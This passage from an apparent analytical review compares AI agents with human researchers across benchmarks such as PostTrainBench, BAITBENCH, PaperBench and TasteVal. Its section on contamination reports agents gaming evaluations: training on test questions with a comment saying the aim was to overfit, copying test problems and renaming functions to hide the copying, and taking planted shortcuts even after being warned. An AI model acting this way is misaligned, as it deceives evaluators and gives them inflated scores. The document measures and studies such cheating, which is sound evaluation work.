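An agent with web access can also look up solutions it hasn't memorized. MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing solutions online. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o search the agents' logs for this and other violations, checked its warnings by hand, and found no actual violations.

About a year and a half later, Rank and colleagues reported much more about contamination in PostTrainBench, where agents search for data to train a small model but may not train it on the test questions. Any contamination is therefore in the small model, not in the agent itself. A language model audited the code and data from each run and raised 23 contamination flags across five of the agents added in a later round. MiniMax M2.5, for example, loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, repeated them ten times in the training data, and stated in a code comment that the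 aim was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems and presented them as its own examples, and once added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

Other cases look more like carelessness, the kind a human engineer in a hurry could show. The public BFCL dataset stores its test questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. Opus 4.6 used a public collection of coding exercises that contained problems derived from the test.

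In the paper's best-known success, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to 89% on BFCL, well above the 67% of Google's own version. But the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL test data. Flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the audit. That score is only as reliable as the auditing model, which Rank and colleagues say may miss violations or flag ones that didn't happen.

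The penalty can also make an agent's score too low. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them in its 12 runs on the coding benchmark HumanEval. Its average there was 24.7%, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.4%. Opus 4.6 would probably have scored higher if it had done the work honestly. Its published average therefore reflects both how well it can train models and how well it follows rules.

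### Raising the score without solving the problem

Sometimes the shortcut is in the data the agent is supposed to model. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted such shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* to see how often agents would take them. The agent gets training data and a public test set, and must improve its score on the public set. Prasad and colleagues then score the same solution on a hidden set where the shortcut doesn't work.

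One task resembles predicting how much each customer will spend when the data contain several rows per customer. The number to predict has three parts:

target = part predictable from the features + customer's own offset + noise

The offset has nothing to do with the features, so a model can't use them to predict it for a new customer. But the same customers appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can average their past spending. This makes its public score look excellent but doesn't help on the hidden set, which contains only new customers. Another task has near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the last task, the answers are coin flips, so no method can reliably beat 50% without cheating.

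Two language models judged whether each final solution depended on a shortcut. The table gives the average share of runs they judged to be cheating, with and without instructions that warned against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts.

| Agent | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
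| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5 looks honest partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. The judges agreed with each other in 93.6% of cases, and a third judge from a different company gave almost the same overall rate.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of the runs without a warning. The agent's only goal was a better score, and averaging a customer's past spending is good practice if the finished model will serve the same customers. The runs with a warning are better evidence of cheating, and more than half of them still relied on a shortcut. Ignorance explains little of this, because in the runs that both judges called cheating, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned the method themselves.

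On the coin-flip task, the typical cheating solution was 25 percentage points less accurate on the hidden set than on the public one, while the typical honest solution lost half a point. These figures are about the closest thing to a measurement of score inflation in machine-learning work. But the designers built these tasks to invite cheating and decided how much a shortcut would raise the score, so the 25-point drop doesn't show how much scores on other benchmarks are inflated.

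How evaluators treat cheating can greatly change a result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. An evaluator who counts a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but one who counts it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which may also be wrong.

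### Tests that reject good work

Faulty benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with tests that decide whether a fix works. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, roughly 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Contamination can help a model pass these tests, because it may reproduce the original fix from its training data when an equally good but different fix would fail.

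Scale AI runs a newer benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Pro. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a second version, which it described as cleaner and harder to game, and acknowledged that benchmarks built from public software projects have limitations. These benchmarks test software engineering, not research, but MLE-bench has similar defects, which would make a competent agent score poorly. Its maintainers' list of known problems includes a chemistry competition in which a data file lacks some of the test molecules, and a speech competition in which the test set has many more kinds of answer than it should.

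### How much of the execution score could be false

The same list puts a rough limit on how much leaks could inflate MLE-bench scores. In four of the 75 competitions, the files reveal the test answers or make a nearly perfect score trivial. If an agent won medals in all four only because of the leaks, its score would be too high by 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points. At worst, the 61.3% systems would fall to 56% and Disarray would fall from 77.8% to about 72%, still far above 16.9%.

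This limit covers only the leaks people have found, not agents' memory of published solutions. To estimate how much that memory affects scores, someone would have to test the same current agents on old and new competitions of equal difficulty. Chan and colleagues reworded old competitions, and Pinchuk used only new ones, so neither study provides this estimate.

Contamination also can't easily explain the agents' engineering performance in the shadow evaluations, since the questions and findings were unpublished. The agents had certainly seen a lot of similar code in training, as any engineer has, but they evidently applied that knowledge to a new problem.

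Nor does contamination always make the gap between executing and choosing look bigger, since a model may also have read which research ideas succeeded. If human scores stay fixed, then

measured gap = true gap + inflation of execution − inflation of choosing

The invented agent ranks at the 80th percentile in execution and the 30th in choosing. If exposure accounts for 10 points of the first figure and 15 of the second, its true ranks are 70 and 15, and the gap is 55 points instead of 50. Evaluators of choosing take precautions against exposure. Jaffe and Sherburn use unreleased tasks, for example, and Zhong and colleagues checked whether models had been exposed to the research they were judging. But comparing a protected test of choosing with an old public test of execution would make the gap look too large, because exposure would mainly inflate the execution score.

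### The advantage of instant feedback

Even on a benchmark free of contamination, high scores may come from quick trial and error, which isn't possible in much of research. Evaluators choose tasks that a program can mark, and on those tasks an agent can usually mark its own attempts too. In MLE-bench, for example, it can set aside part of the training data, try an idea, check the score and try again. An agent whose ideas help only one time in 50 has an 87% chance of finding at least one improvement in 100 independent tries, but only a 6% chance in three.

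Some of the MLE-bench results fit this explanation. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which keeps asking the model to improve its solution and searches among the results, but in only 0.8% with MLAB, a general-purpose scaffold that tended to end its runs early. The success rate of o1-preview doubled to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition and only the best one counted. But trial and error has limits. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate only to 11.8%, and in PostTrainBench the older Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours.

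Human competitors on Kaggle also get quick feedback, often for weeks or months, so these tasks don't give agents a special advantage over them. But an agent's rank among humans on such tasks may not carry over to work where feedback is slow or missing. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed metric, including the speed of training a small language model. They argue that an agent can't use this kind of search to decide what evidence would settle a question or when to start over.

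That argument is right about choosing, but it also applies to parts of execution. Debugging offers quick feedback even in an open-ended project, because a broken script usually crashes. An agent gets no such signal when it forgets to run planned experiments, as Fable 5 did with four of them in the study by Lee and colleagues. Agents may be better at whatever they can check quickly, whether it is choosing or executing.

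If so, agents should choose experiments well when they can see a metric and worse when they can't. A variant of Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark that hides the metric is relevant to this prediction. Agents should also make more mistakes in carrying out a fully specified experiment when they have no tests or score to check their work against. MLE-bench and PostTrainBench can't test this second prediction, because in both the agent can measure its progress as it works.

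## How the human comparison is made

The gap formula uses both human and agent scores, and evaluators have a lot of freedom in how they obtain the human scores. They decide who the people are, how long they get, what help they may use and which of their attempts counts. An error that lowers human scores equally on choosing research directions and carrying out research cancels out, so the comparison creates a false gap only if it affects human scores on the two tasks differently.

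### What a baseline has to fix

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires evaluators to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and their working conditions. Evaluators must also report important differences between the human and AI tests, and justify any difference in how they summarise the two sets of scores. For research tasks, a reader would also want to know how well participants knew the field or codebase, how much computing power they had, whether they could use AI, how many attempts they made, and whether they could revise their work after seeing a result.

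Familiarity with the code can greatly change how an agent compares with a human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave real problems from METR's code to the people who maintained it and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent that matches a professional on such a test may therefore match only a professional who has never seen the code.

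The way contractors are paid also affects the comparison. On METR's larger set of software tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which gave them a reason to guess or give up on a hard task and move on to an easier one. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the contractors' own time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to 8 hours per task. OpenAI's o3 model had a longer horizon, about 110 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low and warn against comparing the two directly.

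Equal time limits don't guarantee equal effort either, because agents often stop early, as some did in the shadow evaluations and in PostTrainBench. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. This prompting gives a better estimate of what the agent can do with ten hours, but it means the agent doesn't have to decide for itself whether to keep working, as a human participant would.

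### Agents led early and people overtook them

RE-Bench, from 2024, contains seven machine-learning tasks. One is to write fast code for a GPU, and another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. People had eight hours to get the highest score they could. They could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues think the human scores may be somewhat too high. According to the summary in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents of that period did better than experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones.

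*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) found the same pattern on longer tasks. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. A language model then marks the work against a detailed checklist that one of the paper's authors helped to write. For the human comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They gave each participant the papers that participant felt most confident about, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks, usually with the same type of GPU as the agent, and could use assistants such as ChatGPT.

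OpenAI's o1 was ahead at first, but it made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. If the test had stopped after six hours, the agent would have seemed better at replicating research.

o1's early lead is weak evidence of research skill, since people were probably still reading the paper while it was writing code. Its later deficit is more informative. It didn't fall behind by quitting, because Starace and colleagues had removed its ability to stop early. They suggest that it could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve it. That sounds more like poor course correction than poor coding, although a checklist score can't separate the two. The 48 hours counted for the humans were also not all human labour, because they included time when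 a participant's machine ran experiments overnight.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no later results for either comparison. Newer agents make better use of long time budgets. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write suitably difficult new tasks for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 when given 45 minutes and 0.541 when given 180, mainly because it had time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust them. This compares the agent with itself, not with people. In July, METR (2026) still described agents as ahead of people on small budgets and behind on large ones, so people apparently still overtook agents as budgets grew, though possibly at a different point than before.

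### Taking the best attempt

PaperBench's human score of 41.4% is based on the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1's 26.6% is an average over repeated runs. The human score is therefore higher than a typical participant's would be, by an amount we can estimate.

The better of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, two independent scores lie 2s/√π apart on average. Therefore:

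expected best of two = mean + s/√π ≈ mean + 0.56s

expected best of three = mean + 3s/(2√π) ≈ mean + 0.85s

If attempts at the same PaperBench paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical participant would have scored about 41.4 − 8.5 = 32.9%, still ahead of o1. The standard deviation would have to be about 17.5 points for selection to explain the whole 14.8-point lead.

The true correction is probably smaller than this. Starace and colleagues picked the best attempt after one week, and only that person continued. The leader at that point might not have finished first, so picking early raises the human score less than picking by final score would. If one-week scores had a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, the correction would be about 0.6 standard deviations, and the standard deviation would have to be about 25 points to explain the whole lead. The human lead over o1 was probably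 real, but smaller than the published figures suggest.

The best of n independent attempts falls on average at the n/(n+1) point of the distribution, even if scores don't follow a bell curve. That is the 67th percentile for two attempts and the 75th for three. An agent exactly as good as the median participant would therefore seem to trail the "human score" in PaperBench.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. Its tasks involve building AI systems for businesses, such as one that checks supplier invoices. Two people attempted each task, with a loose four-hour limit and optional help from Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared their results with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 alone.

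| Task | Better person | Other person | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer data | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

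Compared with the average person, the agent is ahead on three of seven tasks but trails by 4 points overall (on a scale of 0 to 100). Compared with the better person, it is ahead only on slides and trails by 12 points overall. Both comparisons use the same work and differ only in the human baseline. The agent's average also leaves out failed attempts, which favours it.

### Nine agents against two researchers

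The most striking recent claim that agents beat human researchers comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). They studied how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap a method recovers:

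PGR = (new method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

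The two authors tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had far more time. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. We therefore can't tell from the result what two researchers would have achieved by looking for new methods with the same time and money as the agents.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained from many random starting points and kept the result with the highest score. This is the best-of-several problem on a much larger scale, since the expected best of 100 scores drawn from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Others found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

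Luck and cheating probably don't explain most of the improvement, though. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems after the researchers adjusted only its settings. Another selected method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly.

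The study gives mixed evidence about how well agents choose research directions. The agents chose their own experiments and succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. But people had given each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. Without these starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions, and finished with a lower score. The researchers suggest that diversity may matter more than taste, which is plausible when a program can easily score every attempt, but people supplied much of the diversity in this experiment.

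### Comparing costs instead of hours

The work of nine agents over five days is hard to compare in hours with that of two people over seven days, but both cost money. METR (2026) discusses two ways to compare costs. One compares the scores reached for the same money, and the other compares the money needed to reach the same score. The second has no finite answer if an agent never reaches that score.

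In a separate note, METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve equal improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR measured this horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

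To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 24 hours each. METR combined their answers with a language model's estimates for the other entries, and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work. It valued this time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost of each 1% gain to $2,500. Each agent started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000.

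METR estimated an expenditure horizon of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The final improvements were about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, roughly what a person contributes in one or two entries. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when retested. At least in this contest, newer models were better at making progress by spending thousands of dollars.

METR counted the agents' computing costs, which made up 70–90% of the total in most runs, but left out people's. This favours people only slightly. The two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for 25 records between them, or roughly $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 worth of labour.

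The missing human thinking time matters more. One contributor estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them, separately from his work on particular entries. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours METR's interviews gave for a typical improvement. Much of the labour METR left out was therefore spent deciding what to try. Counting it would raise the estimated cost of human work and make the agents look better. If a 1% gain costs $10,000 of human labour, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400. If it costs $1,000, they fall to $120 and $160.

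The agents and people also made different kinds of improvements. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variations, largely of the same few settings. People more often changed the model's design or the underlying software, which is more likely to help with other models. In this contest, the agents could write working code and knew the score after every trial, but still chose less ambitious changes than people. METR notes that big improvements have become harder to find, so some of that caution may have been sensible.

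Cunningham argues more generally in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that returns on agent spending fall more steeply than returns on human spending. Agents tend to either do a task more cheaply than people or be unable to do it at all. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, running it again doesn't help. If so, agents will look like better researchers in a test with a small budget than in one with a large budget.

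### Biases that could create a false gap

Suppose we leave the agents' scores alone and change only the human baseline. From the gap formula,

measured gap = true gap + amount by which people are underrated at executing + amount by which people are overrated at choosing

Several of the biases make agents look worse at choosing research directions than at carrying out research. Short time limits, unfamiliar code and pay that rewards quitting make people look less capable than they are, and these conditions mainly affect tests of execution. Standards that overrate people are more common in tests of choosing. For example, the study in which agents had to reconstruct human decisions used papers selected for talks at a leading conference. That resembles taking the best of a very large number of attempts, although conferences don't select papers only for the quality of their decisions.

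The shadow evaluations have a less obvious version of the same problem. The agents had six days, while the authors had months. The agents got credit for engineering if their code ran and reproduced the results, but reviewers judged their research by the standards of a leading conference. A person given six days might also have produced working code and a weak paper.

Other biases make the gap look too small. The people in RE-Bench, PaperBench and AppSci-Bench could all use AI, which raises human performance on tests that mostly measure execution. MLE-bench gives an agent one day but compares it with Kaggle contestants who often had weeks or months. In testing the choice of research directions, Jaffe and Sherburn barred their 24 experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, which may have lowered human performance.

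Comparing agents with the best human attempt also counts against the idea that measurement creates the gap, at least in one pair of studies. PaperBench, mostly a test of execution, used the best of three people. Jaffe and Sherburn, who also worked on PaperBench, used the best of at least two in their test of choosing experiments. If they used exactly two, the comparison would lower the agent's relative score by 0.85 human standard deviations at executing and 0.56 at choosing, making the gap look about 0.3 standard deviations too small.

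The biases therefore don't all favour one answer, and their net effect depends on which two tests someone compares. A sceptic can reasonably distrust a gap calculated by measuring agents against rushed contractors on one test and published papers on the other. This objection is weaker when the same people do both parts of the work under the same conditions.

AppSci-Bench comes close to that. Its participants had to find out what a simulated client wanted and then build the system. People discovered 83% of the client's requirements on average, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Opus 5. But the systems people built scored only 4 points higher on average than those built by Opus 4.8. Deciding what to ask a client is different from research taste, and the difference between a 24-point lead and a 4-point lead could partly reflect how the two measures are scaled. Still, people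 were clearly better at working out what they needed to know, and differences in time, pay or familiarity can't easily explain why that lead was so much larger than their lead in the finished system.

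## Experiments that separate choosing from coding

In AppSci-Bench, each participant both questioned the client and built the system, so a misunderstanding at the start could spoil the result. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this problem by giving every participant, human or AI, the same coding agent. The participant decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the agent writes and runs all the code. Differences in score should then come mostly from the participants' choices.

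### The same programmer for everyone

TasteVal consists of eight tasks from AI development. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them private to prevent contamination, but they published an example. The participant, called the Researcher, gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average prediction error on clean text, with every language weighted equally. The raw text contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, along with menus, cookie notices and spam. The Researcher has to decide how to filter the text and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu.

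A simple first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. The Coder, Jaffe and Sherburn's term for the programmer, prepares the text, trains the model and reports the error for each language. If the error on Zulu is still high, the Researcher might next ask for stricter filtering or a different number of repeats.

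The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. It isn't told whether a person or a model proposed the experiment, and it is instructed not to fill in missing decisions, draw conclusions or run anything extra. The Researcher works on one experiment at a time and can cancel it midway. A run ends after 40 hours of use of one H100 GPU or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the GPU is idle doesn't count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher may not stop early.

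Two monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, keep the roles apart. One reads each proposal before the Coder gets it and rejects any that contains code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Its verdicts matched those of Jaffe and Sherburn on all 30 proposals from preliminary runs. The other monitor sends back any report in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next. Another copy of the model, the Liaison, can tell the Researcher whether a slow experiment is stuck but gives no research advice.

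The Researcher sees a validation score for each attempt, but only a hidden test score counts. Agents therefore gain less from trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, as some did in the study by Wen and colleagues. Outright cheating seems to have been rare. Jaffe and Sherburn found it in none of the runs by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and in at most 10% of any model's runs.

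### Twenty-four experts

The 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budget as the models, and the typical expert put in 67 hours. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that the experts had experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft Research, but may not represent the most senior researchers.

The 24 human runs average three per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn use the best attempt at each task as the baseline. As in PaperBench, this baseline is higher than a typical participant's result.

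The format may have put the experts at a disadvantage, however, because researchers don't usually have to describe every experiment in full to a programmer who won't fill in any gaps. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 out of 49 proposals in the best human runs, compared with 0.5 out of 24 for Opus 5.5. About three quarters of all human rejections were for missing details. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten, so they were evidently learning the format during the test. The effect on their scores was probably small, since a rejection used no GPU time and no expert ran out of clock time.

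### Measuring taste in GPU-hours

The compute multiplier is the number of GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the number the model needs. By this measure, a researcher with twice the taste can do the same work with half the computing power. On each task, Jaffe and Sherburn use the highest test score that both the expert and the model reached. For example, if the expert took the full 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 3, the multiplier is 3/40, or about 0.08.

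The performance multiplier ignores speed and compares only the final scores:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive baseline) / (expert's score − naive baseline)

The naive baseline is the score of a very simple solution. A model that does no better gets 0, and a model that matches the best expert gets 1.

A direct comparison with the experts works badly for very weak and very strong models. A weak model may finish below the expert's first submission, and the comparison can't show how far below. It also ignores any progress a strong model makes beyond the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three reference points (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5), compare each model with the one closest to it in time, and convert the result to a multiplier relative to the experts. If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5, and Opus 5 is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts,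 the new model's multiplier is 2 × 1.3 = 2.6.

Jaffe and Sherburn therefore got the figure for Opus 5.5 by comparing the model with Opus 5 and converting the result to the experts' scale. The conversion rate between two reference points varies up to ninefold across tasks, so they estimate it separately for each task. When they instead compared every model directly with the experts, the estimated rate of progress hardly changed.

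### The best model beats the best experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually with six runs per task. The table gives some of the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
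| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

In the standard set-up, Opus 5.5 is the only model whose whole interval is above 1. Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5 also have estimates above 1, but these models could plausibly be somewhat worse than the best experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. The errors are strongly correlated across models, so Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

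The Coder and the monitors all run on a Claude model, which might give an advantage to other Claude models that describe experiments in a similar way. Any such advantage probably isn't large. OpenAI's Astra came third among the models in the standard set-up, and the monitor rejected its proposals about as rarely as Opus 5.5's.

In RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents led early but people later overtook them. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for the same pattern by recalculating their results as if the runs had ended sooner. At every cutoff from 10 to 40 GPU-hours, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4, and they found no clear sign that people would overtake it with a longer budget. Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. Fable 5.1 improved its selected solution after the 30th GPU-hour in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often did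 little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution.

The models were also much cheaper. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's salary at $119 an hour. For the price of one expert run, someone could pay for about 32 runs of Opus 5.5 and keep the one with the best validation score. But those runs would also use 32 times as many GPU-hours, and good taste is supposed to save GPU time. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than people for less money, so METR's expenditure horizon (the budget at which people catch up) has no clear value on those tasks.

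### Two very different rates of progress

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months (interval 8.4 to 29.8) throughout the period. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose about 60%, from 0.70 to 1.14.

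Both rates can be correct because the first few experiments on a fixed problem improve the score more than later ones do. Suppose scores are scaled so that an expert's final result is 1, and the expert reaches 0.5 after 5 GPU-hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40. The table shows the multipliers of four invented models that each need all 40 GPU-hours to reach their final score.

| Model's final score | Expert's GPU-hours to that score | Compute multiplier |
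|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1 |

Each step doubles the compute multiplier. The first step requires a 60% higher final score, but the last requires only 11%. A fifth model that reached 1.0 after 20 hours and finished at 1.05 would double the multiplier again with a final score only 5% higher.

This example also suggests that some of the apparent acceleration in December 2025 could come from the shape of the experts' curves. Even if final scores rise steadily, the compute multiplier will seem to accelerate as models approach the part of the curve where experts improve slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn found no statistically significant break in the performance multiplier. But the largest change in its trend came at the same date, so there may have been a smaller acceleration that eight tasks are too few to confirm.

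The current level matters more to the claimed gap than the rate of progress does, and Opus 5.5 is above 1 on both measures. The model's final results were about 14% better than the experts' on a scale that starts from a very simple solution. As Exame points out, a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times as good as a researcher in general.

### Changing the set-up

Separating the roles could have hidden some of the models' ability, because a Researcher who can't read the code or the full logs has less information. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It scored 0.80 (0.38–1.80) alone and 0.84 (0.45–1.78) with a separate Coder. The interval for the ratio of the two scores was 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The combined agent did about three times as many training runs for about half the price, and was slightly more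 likely to act on random changes in the validation score.

This result makes it less likely that having to program makes an agent choose worse experiments, at least when there is a clear score to improve. But the experts always had to work through the Coder, so it is unknown whether they would have done better writing their own code.

More thinking seems to help. Opus 5's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then changed the scaffold so that the model couldn't sit idle until it had produced 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. On the six tasks compared, the model with the new scaffold was 1.38 times as efficient as at the ordinary maximum setting (interval 0.86 to 2.18) and cost 53% more. The interval includes 1, so the improvement could be due to chance. With the new scaffold, the model often wrote numerical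 predictions before seeing a result, listed conditions for cancelling an experiment and read much more of the literature.

An evaluator who used the low setting would have concluded that Opus 5 chose experiments worse than the best experts, even though it can roughly match them. Under-elicitation can therefore matter a lot in tests of choosing. TasteVal can't show whether it matters as much in tests of coding, because it kept the Coder's reasoning effort fixed.

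The check most relevant to open-ended research removed the metric from four tasks. The Researcher was told that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, and had no validation data or scores. The new task descriptions still gave enough guidance that success wouldn't depend mainly on luck. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, so both models lost roughly half their efficiency. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

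These drops fit the prediction that agents choose experiments worse when they can't see a metric. People would presumably do worse too, but Jaffe and Sherburn tested experts only with the metric visible. The 0.54 compares Opus 5 without the metric to experts with it, so it is a lower limit on how Opus 5 compares with people under equal conditions. If the experts had also lost half their efficiency, Opus 5 would still be about level with them.

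Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and those scores often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5, the newer model, seems to have been better at deciding what to measure, which is closer to open-ended research than improving a given score.

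### Predictions and new ideas

A Researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs and asked models to predict each validation score from the description and the earlier results in the same run. They then compared the size of each error with how much scores had typically been changing:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between consecutive earlier scores

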